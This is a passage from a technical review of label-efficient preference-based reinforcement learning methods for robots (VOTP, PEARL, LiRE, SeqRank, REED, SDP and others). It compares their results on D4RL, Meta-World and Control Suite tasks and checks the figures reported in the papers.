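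After VOTP labels the pairs, the remaining steps are standard. A reward model trains on the true and inferred labels, with states and actions as input instead of video, and IQL trains the policy. The reward model also trains on temporal crops, which keep 64 of 100 steps on D4RL and 42 of 64 on Meta-World.

### The ten-label comparison

Luu and colleagues compared VOTP with eight other methods on eight datasets, with ten labelled pairs and five runs each. The two strongest of the other methods also make more use of a few labels. LiRE, from *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2024), arranges clips in ranked lists. *Flow to Better* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) generates improved behaviour with a diffusion model, the kind of network that also produces images from noise. The "Correct labels" column shows results for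 an ordinary reward model that received a script's label for every pair whose label VOTP had to infer.

| Dataset | LiRE | Flow-to-Better | VOTP | Correct labels | Accuracy of VOTP's labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 52.1 | 90.5 | 91.1 | 91.3 | not measured |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 106.3 | 111.9 | 105.7 | 101.9 | 90.3% |
| Walker2D, medium-replay | 71.3 | 62.8 | 66.3 | 66.9 | 98.8% |
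| Walker2D, medium-expert | 109.7 | 76.5 | 108.1 | 109.6 | 93.6% |
| Door Open | 84.0 | 43.2 | 84.0 | 90.4 | 93.1% |
| Drawer Open | 70.0 | 52.8 | 71.2 | 80.4 | 97.4% |
| Plate Slide | 38.0 | 41.6 | 57.6 | 62.4 | 95.2% |
| Sweep Into | 64.0 | 56.8 | 57.6 | 59.0 | 67.0% |
| Average | 74.4 | 67.0 | 80.2 | 82.7 | 90.8% |

The averages in the last row are calculated from the rows above it. Some averages printed in the paper don't match the scores they summarize. For example, the paper lists an average of 80.1 for correct labels on Meta-World, but the four scores average 73.

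A reward model trained on the ten labels alone averaged 48.2 over the eight datasets, and adding SURF's pseudo-labels raised that to 54.9, despite the hopper failures. VOTP averaged 80.2, close to the 82.7 achieved with correct labels. On the seven datasets where Luu and colleagues measured accuracy, 90.8% of VOTP's labels agreed with the script, excluding ties. LEASE started with 100 true labels, and 87.4% of its pseudo-labels were correct after screening, though on different tasks.

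VOTP's lead over LiRE is less secure than it appears from the averages. LiRE scored at least as high as VOTP on five of the eight datasets, and most of the gap comes from hopper-medium-replay, where LiRE's standard deviation was 27. The human answers for that dataset cover a fixed set of pairs, but LiRE has to choose its own pairs, so the two methods may not have had equivalent labels. The score of 91.3 for correct labels on this dataset is also odd, because scripted labels were otherwise ineffective there.

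Luu and colleagues tested the two main parts of VOTP separately. To test the encoder, they replaced S3D with two image networks, R3M and CLIP, which process frames one by one. The image networks generally did worse, especially on walker2d and Door Open, which suggests that motion matters. Luu and colleagues kept S3D because it did well across tasks. It has 31 million parameters, while two other video networks, VideoCLIP and InternVideo, have 208 million and 478 million.

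To test the matching, they kept S3D and replaced optimal transport with three simpler rules:

- copy the label of the most similar labelled pair;
- compare each clip with the average preferred clip and the average rejected clip;
- average all the labels, giving more weight to similar pairs.

VOTP did clearly better than all three. The group averages did worse than copying the nearest pair, probably because an average blurs the details that distinguish a good attempt from a poor one. Weighted averaging helped on some tasks but was still noticeably worse and less stable than VOTP. The type of distance hardly mattered, with Euclidean distance averaging 71.3 on six datasets and cosine distance 70.7.

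The fixed amounts of material probably explain part of the advantage. If A looks unusual and so is 10 units farther from every labelled clip, the total distance of every possible plan rises by the same amount, and the match doesn't change. Simple similarity rules lack this protection. The protection may also help explain why VOTP still worked on altered scenes. Luu and colleagues changed the lighting, textures or background of only the unlabelled clips. Average success on two drawer and door tasks ranged from 73.6% to 81.6%, compared with 77.6% for unaltered clips.

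### Why Sweep Into did well with poor labels

In the Sweep Into task, a robot arm pushes a puck into a hole. A third of VOTP's labels were wrong, yet its policy succeeded 57.6% of the time, against 59.0% with correct labels. The gap was small partly because labels could make only a limited difference. A policy trained with every reward at zero succeeded 46.6% of the time, so correct labels added about 12 points and VOTP's added 11. The two scores with labels also had standard deviations of 14 and 7 points over five runs, so VOTP's true disadvantage could easily be 10 points or more.

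Accuracy also weights all pairs equally. Suppose two clips show the arm wandering far from the puck, and the script gives one a slightly higher total. Out of 100 labels, a wrong one here lowers accuracy by one point, as much as a wrong label on a pair with one successful sweep and one failure, but it does the policy much less harm. Luu and colleagues don't report which pairs VOTP got wrong. If the errors were spread evenly over similar pairs, 67 correct labels against 33 wrong ones would still move the learned reward in the right direction.

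Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024) found in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* that human and synthetic labels didn't have to agree strongly to produce policies of similar quality. Low label accuracy is therefore a sign that the reward may be wrong, but it doesn't by itself predict a poor policy.

### What matching costs

VOTP needs video of every clip it labels, so when a dataset contains only joint angles and positions, someone has to render them as images. To limit this rendering, Luu and colleagues fixed the number of unlabelled pairs in advance. With that number fixed, a higher threshold leaves fewer labels, and on hopper-medium-replay too high a threshold slightly lowered the score. They tuned the threshold for each dataset, which creates the same difficulty for new tasks as in SURF and LEASE.

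VOTP's computing time is modest when there are few true labels. On one graphics card, S3D processed 50,000 clips in about 20 minutes, and VOTP then labelled 10,000 pairs in 9 seconds using ten true labels. With 500 true labels, the labelling took an hour, or under 7 minutes when VOTP labelled 100 pairs at a time. Policy training took about an hour and a half.

The encoder itself poses a more basic risk. Luu and colleagues acknowledge that any bias in the pretrained network may pass into the reward and the policy. S3D learned from videos of people, and it can't represent what a camera doesn't capture, such as how hard a gripper squeezes an egg. If the network encodes two clips similarly but a person would judge them differently, VOTP will tend to repeat the error on every similar pair.

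### Transferring labels from another task

VOTP compares clips of the same robot doing the same task. Distances between clips from different tasks mean much less. Liu, Du and colleagues (2024), in *PEARL*, therefore compare distances within each task. Their plan *T* matches source clips *x* with target clips *y* by minimising

$$\sum_{i,i',j,j'} \bigl|\,d_s(x_i,x_{i'}) - d_t(y_j,y_{j'})\,\bigr|^2\; T_{ij}\,T_{i'j'}$$

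Here *d*ₛ and *d*ₜ are the distances within the source and target tasks. The objective is small when clips that are close together in the source task are matched to clips that are close together in the target task. Its minimum is the Gromov-Wasserstein distance.

The source task supplies only four clips, two from a competent policy and two from a random one, with preference labels for all six pairs. In the target task, PEARL sorts the clips into two clusters and draws two clips from each. It then labels each target pair with an average of the source labels, weighted by how well the plan matches that pair to each source pair, and rounds the result to 0 or 1.

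The formula uses only distances within a task, so it doesn't directly indicate which cluster is good. Suppose the two competent source clips are 1 unit apart, the two random ones are 5 apart, and every competent clip is 10 from every random one. In the target task, the clips in one cluster are 2 apart, those in the other are 6 apart, and the clusters are again 10 apart. The formula gives 0.25 for matching the competent pair with the tighter target cluster and 4.25 for the opposite match. PEARL chooses the match with the lower value, so if good behaviour is more varied than bad behaviour in the target task, it will reverse the preference between the clusters.

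Across ten pairs of source and target tasks, the transferred labels were right 74.9% of the time, ranging from 63.2% to 87.0%. Liu, Du and colleagues found no improvement from using 8 or 16 source clips instead of 4 in the two cases they tested. Accuracy tended to be higher when the tasks were more similar, and the method did worse on D4RL's locomotion tasks.

PEARL copes with the wrong labels by predicting each reward as a normal distribution. It trains on the mean and on random draws from the distribution, and an extra loss term keeps the variance from shrinking to zero. This raised average success from 70.6% to 78.1%. A model trained on 100 to 1,000 scripted labels from the target task reached 83.8%. On the eight Meta-World combinations, a simpler rule that directly compared clips across tasks reached 38.1%, against 84.0% for PEARL, so the alignment matters there.

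Sweep Into again had the least accurate labels of the Meta-World tasks. With a button-pressing task as the source, 69.5% of its labels were correct, but the policy trained on them still succeeded 80.0% of the time, compared with 86.0% with scripted labels. PEARL compares states and VOTP compares video, so the video encoder is probably not the only cause of the low accuracy on this task.

PEARL trains its reward model without labels from the target task, but for the Meta-World experiments, Liu, Du and colleagues collected the target data by running PEBBLE on each target task with 2,000 to 8,000 scripted labels. The recordings therefore come from a robot that was already learning the task, and a new task might not have such useful recordings. The method also requires the source and target tasks to have the same actions, and it becomes slow with high-dimensional inputs such as images.

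### Deducing labels from a ranking

If a teacher prefers clip B to clip A and clip C to clip B, an algorithm that assumes preferences are transitive can infer without asking that the teacher also prefers C to A. *Sequential Preference Ranking for Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduces SeqRank, which offers two ways of choosing questions so that such inferences become common.

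In sequential comparison, the teacher compares each new clip with the previous one. Two clips that are *d* places apart yield a label only if all the clips from one to the other get steadily better or steadily worse, which has a probability of 2/(*d* + 1)! for clips in random order. In root comparison, the teacher compares each new clip with the best one so far. A new winner gains a label against every earlier clip, while a loser gains only the label from the answer itself. For *M* clips this gives an average of

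$$2\Bigl(M - \sum_{n=1}^{M}\frac{1}{n}\Bigr)$$

labelled pairs from *M* − 1 answers.

LiRE uses more comparisons per clip to build a complete ranking. It places each new clip by binary search. The teacher compares the clip with the one in the middle of the list, then with the one in the middle of the half where it belongs, and so on. Clips that the teacher calls equal share a place. For ten clips without ties, the methods compare as follows.

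| Method | Answers | Labelled pairs, on average | Pairs per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs, 18 clips | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| Sequential comparison | 9 | 12.4 | 1.4 |
| Root comparison | 9 | 14.1 | 1.6 |
| Complete ranked list | about 22, at most 25 | 45 | 2.0 |

Hwang and colleagues put the long-run average for sequential comparison at 1.392 pairs per answer. Adding up the probabilities above gives 2(*e* − 2), or about 1.44, so their figure seems slightly too low. Root comparison approaches 2 pairs per answer as the number of clips grows, while a complete list keeps giving more pairs per answer. Choi and colleagues limited each list to 100 answers, which was enough to place about 47 clips and gave an average of 11.3 pairs per answer. The same number of answers about separate pairs would have covered 200 clips, so the robot learns about fewer examples of behaviour from a list.

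The derived pairs contain no new information about the teacher. A reward model gives each clip a single total, so if C's total exceeds B's and B's exceeds A's, C's must exceed A's. A model that gets every direct answer right therefore gets every derived pair right too. The derived pairs do change the emphasis of training, because the best clip in a list of ten now appears in nine pairs, and the loss raises its reward relative to the other clip in each. Asking about the same clip several times also places it on a common scale with many others.

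The experiments suggest that other factors matter more than the number of pairs. On six Meta-World tasks with 1,000 to 20,000 scripted labels, Hwang and colleagues measured average success of 65.7% with separate pairs, 66.5% with sequential comparison and 82.1% with root comparison. Sequential comparison produced about 40% more pairs but almost no gain in success. Root comparison may do better because its questions always include the best clip so far, which shows the behaviour the policy should reach. Participants in a user study also found it the least tiresome, rating their satisfaction at 3.93 out of 5, compared with 2.20 for separate pairs.

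LiRE changes the preference predictor as well. It replaces exp(*r*) in the Bradley-Terry formula with *r* itself, where *r* is the clip's total reward and must be positive:

$$P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^0) = \frac{r(\sigma^1)}{r(\sigma^1) + r(\sigma^0)}$$

Only the ratio of the totals matters now. For each clip in a list to beat the next one with a probability of 0.75, the totals must triple at every place, so the best clips stand out strongly. With 500 scripted labels on three Meta-World tasks, Choi and colleagues' results give these average success rates over six runs:

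| | Separate pairs | Ranked lists |
|---|---|---|
| Usual exponential formula | 37.0% | 48.8% |
| Linear formula | 52.9% | 75.4% |

The linear formula alone helped more than the lists alone, and the combination did best. Choi and colleagues created these datasets because even wrong rewards often produce good results on D4RL. Over all eight tasks in their main test, LiRE averaged 74.8% success, against 61.8% for SeqRank with the linear formula. Longer lists helped. On a lever-pulling task, success rose from about 70% when each list used at most 10 answers to 99.3% when a single list used all 500. The exception to LiRE's lead was the Sweep task, where an ordinary reward model trained on separate pairs beat it 90.8% to 75.9% with 1,000 labels.

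### How one wrong answer spreads through a list

Suppose nine clips are already in the right order and the tenth is better than all of them. The teacher first compares it with the middle clip and gives the wrong answer. The search continues among the four worst clips, and correct answers then place the new clip just above them, so its pairs with the five clips above it all get the wrong label. One error in about 22 answers has corrupted 5 of 45 labels, or 11%. If each answer had labelled a separate pair, one error would have corrupted less than 5% of the labels. The misplaced clip can also cause errors in later searches. A wrong answer in the last step of a search does less damage because it only swaps two neighbours.

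Root comparison can do worse. If the tenth clip is the worst but the teacher prefers it to the best, that clip gains nine labels, all of them wrong. These errors don't cancel out as scattered ones would, because they all overrate the same clip.

When Choi and colleagues randomly flipped up to 30% of the scripted answers, LiRE's success fell less than that of a model trained on separate pairs. Random flips are a mild test, though, because people can be inconsistent in systematic ways. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that researchers have observed cycles in human preferences, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. A ranked list cannot represent such a cycle, and neither can any reward model that gives each clip a single total.

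Transitivity can fail even with an error-free script. In Choi and colleagues' main experiments, the script called two clips equal if their totals differed by less than 12.5. Given clips with totals of 100, 110 and 120, it would call the first and second equal, and the second and third equal, but prefer the third to the first. If the script compares the second clip with each of the other two, LiRE puts all three in one group and labels the first and third a tie.

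Ranking also requires control over which questions are asked, as *ResponseRank* (2025) points out, so it can't fully use an existing set of unrelated comparisons. Each question in a list depends on the previous answer, so several people can't work on one list at the same time, although they could build separate lists. In theory, asking a teacher to rank more options per question should help, but earlier guarantees didn't improve with longer rankings and could even get worse. *Preference-based Reinforcement Learning beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (Lee, Yi and Oh, 2025) provides a guarantee that does improve with longer rankings.

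### Generating new clips

An algorithm can also create new segments similar to those a person has judged, instead of labelling recorded ones. *SEQUEL* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2024) does this with a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each segment into a short code and can turn a code back into a segment. It decodes points between the codes of existing segments to produce new ones for the reward model to compare. This aims to add variety while staying true to what the person meant. SEQUEL avoids synthetic pairs for which the reward model's predictions are too uncertain, so it still depends partly on those predictions.

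Blending two good clips can produce a bad one. Marta and colleagues tested their method with people in a simulated social navigation task, where a robot moves among pedestrians. If one clip passes a pedestrian on the left and another passes on the right, a path halfway between them could hit the pedestrian. The autoencoder may also produce movements that the robot can't perform. *Limited Preference Data?* later applied the same approach to language models. It perturbs the codes of written answers, and generates extra training pairs 18 times faster than a method that writes new text.

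*Flow to Better* argues that accurate rewards for single steps are hard to learn from a teacher's judgements of whole trajectories, and that inaccurate rewards can misguide the policy. Its diffusion model generates a better trajectory from a poor one, and the policy can then learn by imitating the result.

In Luu and colleagues' comparison, Flow-to-Better had the best score of any method on hopper-medium-expert (111.9), but scored only 76.5 on walker2d-medium-expert, where even a zero reward gave 100.7. On Meta-World it averaged 48.6%, against 67.6% for VOTP. They tuned most of the other methods but ran Flow-to-Better with its default settings because each run took about two days, compared with less than two hours for VOTP.

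## Using unlabelled behaviour without guessing preferences

Matching, ranking and synthesis all give the reward model more preference labels to train on. Unlabelled behaviour can also help without extra labels. It records what follows each action, regardless of what people prefer, and an engineer may know that some recordings are poor before a teacher compares any pairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) treats learning from the behaviour itself as separate from pseudo-labelling. One of its examples is REED (Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics), the dynamics-aware reward model of Metcalf and colleagues.

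### Teaching the reward model how the robot moves

A reward model trained on 50 labels has to learn from them both how the robot's states relate to one another and which behaviour the teacher likes. The 50 labelled pairs of 50-step segments contain at most 5,000 steps. On REED's schedule for Walker-walk, the replay buffer holds about 190,000 steps by the last session with the teacher, and the network can learn about movement from all of them.

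REED divides the reward network into an encoder, which turns the state and action at step *t* into a list of features, and a final layer, which computes the reward from those features. For the auxiliary task, another linear layer uses the same features to predict the encoding of the next state. The encoder processes states and actions separately before combining them. *Rewards Encoding Environment Dynamics Improves Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Metcalf, Sarabia and Theobald, 2022) explains that the next state's encoding must not depend on the next action, because otherwise the reward would depend on the policy.

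Let ŷ be the prediction and *y* the encoding of the state that actually followed, after a few small layers have compressed both. Metcalf and colleagues tried two losses, one called distillation and the other contrastive:

$$L_{\text{distil}} = -\cos\bigl(\hat y_{t+1},\, \mathrm{sg}(y_{t+1})\bigr)$$

$$L_{\text{contrast}} = -\log \frac{\exp\bigl(\cos(\hat y_{t+1}, \mathrm{sg}(y_{t+1}))/T\bigr)}{\sum_{k:\, s_k \ne s_{t+1}} \exp\bigl(\cos(y_{t+1}, \hat y_k)/T\bigr)}$$

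The cosine is 1 when two encodings point in the same direction, and sg means that training adjusts the prediction but not its target. An encoder could minimise the distillation loss by giving every state the same encoding, which would make every cosine 1 but leave the features useless. The contrastive loss prevents this by requiring each prediction to match its own next state better than the predictions for other steps in the batch do. The temperature *T* is 0.005, so a cosine of 0.92 counts about 55 (e⁴) times as much as one of 0.90.

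Each session then runs as follows.

1. The encoder trains on the auxiliary loss, using all the transitions collected so far.
2. The algorithm copies the encoder into the reward model.
3. PEBBLE's loop continues as usual, from the choice of questions to the training of the policy.

Because the auxiliary training comes before the questions, the reward models have already seen the newest behaviour when the algorithm chooses what to ask.

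### REED's results

Metcalf and colleagues tested budgets of 50 to 2,000 labels on locomotion tasks and 2,500 to 20,000 on manipulation tasks. The scores below come from the same experiments as their comparison of SURF with PEBBLE, and a score of 1 again means matching the performance of SAC trained on the true reward.

| Task | Labels | SURF | REED, contrastive | REED, distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
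| Walker-walk | 50 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Walker-walk | 500 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Quadruped-walk | 50 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.65 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| Cheetah-run | 50 | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| Cheetah-run | 500 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.40 | 0.49 | collapsed |
| Button Press | 10,000 | 0.68 | 0.65 | collapsed |
| Sweep Into | 2,500 | 0.25 | 0.21 | collapsed |
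| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.48 | 0.47 | collapsed |

The paper's main table lists 0.31 for contrastive REED on Quadruped-walk with 50 labels, but the abstract, the appendix and the 2022 version all give 0.83. The main table seems to have swapped this entry with another method's.

On locomotion, contrastive REED averages 0.85 over the six conditions, compared with 0.61 for SURF and 0.52 for PEBBLE. On manipulation, REED and SURF both average 0.45. The distillation loss collapsed on manipulation because Meta-World observations are so similar, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 in the buffer.

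The paper claims that REED needs a tenth as many labels as PEBBLE. When the input is joint angles and positions, this holds on only one of the three locomotion tasks, Quadruped-walk, where 50 labels with REED beat 500 with PEBBLE (0.83 against 0.56). On Walker-walk, REED needed 100 labels to match PEBBLE with 500. On Cheetah-run, 50 labels with REED did about as well as 200 with PEBBLE. When the input is camera images, 50 labels with contrastive REED beat 500 with PEBBLE on all three tasks: Walker-walk (0.28 against 0.11), Quadruped-walk (0.53 against 0.23) and Cheetah-run (0.05 against 0.02), where both methods did very poorly.

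REED also changes the network's architecture, so Metcalf and colleagues tested PEBBLE with the new architecture but without the auxiliary loss. They conclude that the architecture makes no meaningful difference. Averaging their scores over the label budgets supports this for locomotion but not for manipulation:

| Task | PEBBLE | New architecture only | Contrastive REED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-walk | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
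| Quadruped-walk | 0.72 | 0.73 | 1.12 |
| Button Press | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Sweep Into | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

On the two manipulation tasks, the new architecture did at least as well without the dynamics loss, so REED's gain over PEBBLE there could come entirely from encoding states and actions separately.

Another control suggests that the dynamics do matter for locomotion. With camera images as input, Metcalf and colleagues replaced next-state prediction with a loss that matches each image to an altered copy of itself. On Walker-walk, this raised PEBBLE's average score from 0.09 to 0.20, while REED reached 0.43 with distillation and 0.46 with the contrastive loss. With only 50 labels, the image-matching loss didn't help.

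Training the encoder to predict movement can also make the preference predictions less accurate. On Sweep Into with camera images, more frequent auxiliary training had this effect, so Metcalf and colleagues ran it at only every fifth reward update.

### Dynamics don't reveal what people want

Next-state prediction can teach an encoder that two different sets of joint angles both lead to a step forward. The reward model can then apply a label for one set to the other. But the encoder learns equally well from walking forwards and walking backwards, and the reward model can learn which one the teacher wants only from the labels.

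A feature that helps little with predicting movement may matter a great deal to a person. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) describes a similar limitation of its method, which uses a model of the robot's behaviour to estimate which states are important and shifts the predicted reward towards them. The method assumes that these states are also important to people, but different people may care about different states.

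*Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning* shapes the features differently, making distances between them reflect the number of actions between states. Together with a second loss on unlabelled trajectories, this improved on PEBBLE in one locomotion task and one manipulation task.

Scripts generated all the labels in the REED experiments. In their later study of synthetic labellers, Metcalf and colleagues trained reward models with REED's auxiliary loss on answers from 2,033 crowd workers. They didn't compare these with models trained without the loss, so the study doesn't show whether REED reduces the number of human labels needed.

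### Starting from poor behaviour

Muslimani and Taylor's method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training (SDP), starts from recordings that an engineer has reason to think show poor behaviour. In the main experiments, these recordings were 50,000 steps of random actions.

1. SDP gives every recorded step the lowest possible reward, *r*ₘᵢₙ, which is zero in these tasks.
2. The reward model trains to predict that value by minimising the squared error (r̂(*s*,*a*) − *r*ₘᵢₙ)².
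3. The recordings go into the policy's replay buffer. The robot acts for a while and the policy trains, which produces new behaviour.
4. The teacher compares clips of the new behaviour only, and ordinary preference learning begins.

Muslimani and Taylor also call the zeros pseudo-labels, but each zero is a reward for a single step, not a preference between clips, and doesn't depend on the model's predictions.

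An untrained reward model gives random scores. If it gives 0.2 per step for lying on the ground, a 50-step clip of a fallen robot earns 10 points, and the policy may learn to fall until the teacher's answers correct the error. SDP removes such accidental rewards from common poor states before the teacher is asked the first question. The teacher's answers can then help the model distinguish better behaviour from worse, instead of teaching it that flailing is bad.

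A network could satisfy the pre-training loss by predicting zero for everything, so pre-training may not teach it anything about quality. Muslimani and Taylor tested this on Walker-walk, where pre-training on real states and actions did much better than either setting all the network's weights to zero or pre-training on random numbers. The real recordings matter, but these tests don't show what the network learns from them.

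Pre-training a reward model can also hurt later learning. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes a model that trained on demonstrations with a squared-error loss, then switched to preferences. Its gradients fell to nearly zero at the switch, and it stopped learning. SDP may avoid this because it pushes all the scores towards the same value. The preference predictor then starts near 0.5 for every pair, where the loss on a new label has a slope of about 0.5. If a model starts with large score differences between clips, the slope can be near zero on many pairs.

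### SDP's results

Muslimani and Taylor added SDP to four preference-learning algorithms and tested each on nine tasks. SDP significantly improved the final score or the average score over training in 23 of the 36 combinations, and never made either significantly worse. Their p-values match one-sided tests. With two-sided tests, 20 combinations would still show a significant improvement. The table shows final returns, or success rates for manipulation tasks, averaged over five runs with a scripted teacher.

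| Task | Labels | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with SDP | SURF | SURF with SDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 48 | 226 | 534 | 83 | 324 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 174 | 490 | 202 | 436 |
| Cheetah-run | 200 | 583 | 705 | 643 | 682 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 350 | 753 | 551 | 768 |
| Hammer | 7,500 | 10% | 66% | 0% | 36% |
| Door Unlock | 500 | 42% | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Door Lock | 500 | 38% | 80% | 70% | 60% |
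| Drawer Open | 1,000 | 4% | 36% | 20% | 80% |
| Window Open | 200 | 34% | 54% | 14% | 66% |

The algorithms without SDP also received the random recordings, for both the policy and the reward model. This makes the comparison fair in one respect, but it may have weakened those algorithms. If their questions could include the random clips, the teacher wasted answers on comparing one random clip with another. PEBBLE scored 174 on Walker-walk with 100 labels, well below the 389 in the earlier comparison from *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, although other settings differed too.

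SDP also worked with labels from people. Of sixteen participants, seven trained robots on Pendulum-swingup with 40 labels and twelve on Cartpole-swingup with 48 (three did both tasks). Each participant trained one robot with SDP and one with PEBBLE. SDP did significantly better on both tasks, in either the final score or the average over training. Muslimani and Taylor chose these simple tasks because they need few labels, and twelve of the participants had a background in AI or machine learning. A session on one task lasted 1 to 1.5 hours, although the 96 answers for two Cartpole-swingup robots would take only eight minutes at 5 seconds each.

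### When the recordings contain good behaviour

SDP failed on Cheetah-run when Muslimani and Taylor used recordings from a fully trained policy. It had trained the reward model to give excellent running zero reward. The teacher's questions leave out the original recordings, so the teacher can't correct this until the robot produces similar running again.

SDP can still help when the recordings include some good behaviour. In Quadruped-walk, a random policy earned rewards as high as 0.9997 out of 1 on some steps, yet SDP more than doubled PEBBLE's final score. In another experiment, the recordings came from partly trained policies for a related task, such as standing instead of walking. These policies earned about 15% to 20% of a fully trained policy's score on their own task, and their recordings helped about as much as random behaviour did. Muslimani and Taylor didn't test recordings from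 policies between this level and full competence, so it is unclear how much good behaviour SDP can tolerate.

PEBBLE rescores its replay buffer, which limits the damage from incorrect zero rewards. When Muslimani and Taylor kept those rewards fixed at zero, performance on Walker-walk fell. In Walker-walk tests where the teacher rated single clips, using 5,000 steps of poor behaviour gave worse results than using 15,000 or 50,000, which gave about equal results.

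Two recent works use failures without giving them all the same reward. *Robometer* (2026) trains a general reward model on over a million trajectories from 21 robot platforms and learns from failed attempts by comparing trajectories. *Position* (2026) gives descriptions and videos of robot failures to an existing reward model as examples, and reports that even modest amounts of this data improve the model's agreement with human preferences. Both can in principle distinguish a near miss from a complete failure, but they need more information about each attempt than SDP does.

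### Compared and combined with pseudo-labels

Pseudo-labelling relies on the reward model being right when it is confident. REED assumes that features that predict movement are also useful for judging it. If they aren't, the reward model still learns what to reward from the teacher's labels, but with poorer features. SDP relies on someone knowing that the recordings show poor behaviour. Its errors enter before the teacher's first label and don't multiply as the model becomes more confident. In pseudo-labelling, a wrong label can lead the model to produce more wrong labels of the same kind.

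Metcalf and colleagues describe REED and SURF as complementary but didn't test them together. Muslimani and Taylor combined SDP with SURF. They report significant gains over SURF alone on four of the nine tasks, but they seem to have swapped SURF's p-values on Door Unlock and Window Open with those of another algorithm in their tables. Recalculating the tests from the printed averages and intervals gives significant gains on six tasks.

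Pseudo-labels added little once SDP was in place. On the four Control Suite tasks, SDP averaged 620 with PEBBLE and 553 with SURF. On the five manipulation tasks, the averages were 63% and 64%. SURF had no clear advantage without SDP either, averaging 370 against PEBBLE's 333 on the Control Suite and 25% against 26% on manipulation. Both reward models here trained for the same number of epochs on every task except Window Open, unlike in SURF's published commands. SURF's lack of a clear advantage here fits the suspicion that longer training accounts for part of its original gain.

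## How few labels have been enough

Researchers have reported good policies from as few as ten preference labels in an offline experiment, and have used 10,000 on a single task in an online one. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because an offline policy can copy competent behaviour from its recordings, while an online robot starts without any and has to learn nearly everything about the task from the labels.

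### Online: from 50 labels to 10,000

Park and colleagues trained SURF and PEBBLE on Walker-walk with 50, 100, 200 and 400 labels. SURF did better each time, and its lead was largest at 50 and 100. When Metcalf and colleagues later reran the comparison, SURF scored more than twice as high as PEBBLE at 50 labels and nearly the same at 500. Pseudo-labels and cropping therefore helped most when neither method had enough labels to do the task well.

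Even for this one task, it is hard to say how many labels are enough. With 100 labels, SURF's return was 611 in one of the earlier comparisons and 202 in another, out of about 1,000 for a perfect policy. The two comparisons used different training settings.

The best-known reduction in labels comes from Window Open, where SURF matched SAC with 400 labels and PEBBLE had originally used 2,500. The result shows that 400 labels can be enough for this task. SURF may not have cut the requirement sixfold, though, because PEBBLE's original manipulation experiments never tried fewer than 2,500 labels, and fewer might have been enough.

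SURF also used longer clips than PEBBLE, so its teacher judged almost as much footage with far fewer answers. PEBBLE's teacher compared pairs of 10-step clips, so 2,500 answers covered 50,000 steps of behaviour. SURF's clips were 60 steps long before cropping, so 400 answers covered 48,000 steps. PEBBLE's teacher answered all 2,500 questions within roughly the first 94,000 steps of training, while SURF's 400 were spread across 200,000 steps, so SURF's teacher saw more of the later behaviour.

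A fairer test gives both methods 400 labels. Park and colleagues report a success rate of about 100% for SURF and 50% for PEBBLE, although SURF's reward model may also have trained for longer. They didn't keep adding labels to PEBBLE until it matched SURF, so the test doesn't show how many times fewer labels SURF needs. Muslimani and Taylor later tested SURF on the same task with only 200 labels, and it succeeded 14% of the time.

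Park and colleagues used a much larger budget for Hammer, giving SURF and PEBBLE 10,000 labels each. They asked 50 questions every 5,000 steps, so collecting the labels took a million steps. Each question showed two 60-step clips, so the teacher judged 1.2 million steps of footage, more than the robot had produced by then. On Window Open, the footage amounted to about a quarter of the robot's experience. SURF still beat PEBBLE on Hammer, but 10,000 is hardly a small number of labels. Hammer may need fewer, since Park and colleagues don't report results for a smaller budget. In Muslimani and Taylor's experiments, though, SURF had 7,500 labels for Hammer and ended with a success rate of 0%.

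### Offline label curves

Luu and colleagues varied the number of true labels between 5 and 1,000, depending on the benchmark, and compared each result with the score IQL reached with the true reward. A reward model trained on true labels alone needed roughly 50 to 100 to match that score on D4RL, and about 1,000 on Meta-World. Earlier studies mostly used up to 500 labels on D4RL and up to 10,000 on Meta-World, so some probably collected more than they needed.

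Except on walker2d-medium-replay, VOTP, which infers extra labels by matching video clips, needed fewer labels than SURF or training on true labels alone to match the score from training with the true reward. With ten labels, VOTP equalled or passed that score on Door Open, Plate Slide and both hopper datasets, and fell short on the other four. On Door Open it reached 84.0%, against 79.2% with the true reward, but the standard deviations were 8.4 and 5.9 points over five runs, so it is safer to call this a tie. Ten labels would still be far fewer than training on true labels alone needs, if that takes about 1,000.

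On Door Open, an ordinary reward model given correct labels for all the extra pairs outperformed the true reward, reaching 90.4%. A method that matches the true reward may therefore still improve with more or better labels.

LEASE appears to need very few labels as well. When Liu and colleagues cut the number of true labels from 100 to 20, the average score fell from 64.4 to 63.6 on six locomotion datasets and from 71.3 to 68.6 on six Adroit datasets. The largest drop was on pen-expert, from 113.8 to 102.5. They say the average drops are small because D4RL's rewards are relatively simple and can be learned reasonably well from a few labels.

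Another explanation is that the scores barely depend on the labels. When Liu and colleagues ran the locomotion comparison with CQL, a reward model trained on 2,000 labels averaged 64.5. Going from 20 labels to 2,000 therefore changed the average by less than one point, even though they found the preference predictor became more accurate as labels were added. This comparison can't show whether 20 labels are enough to learn the reward.

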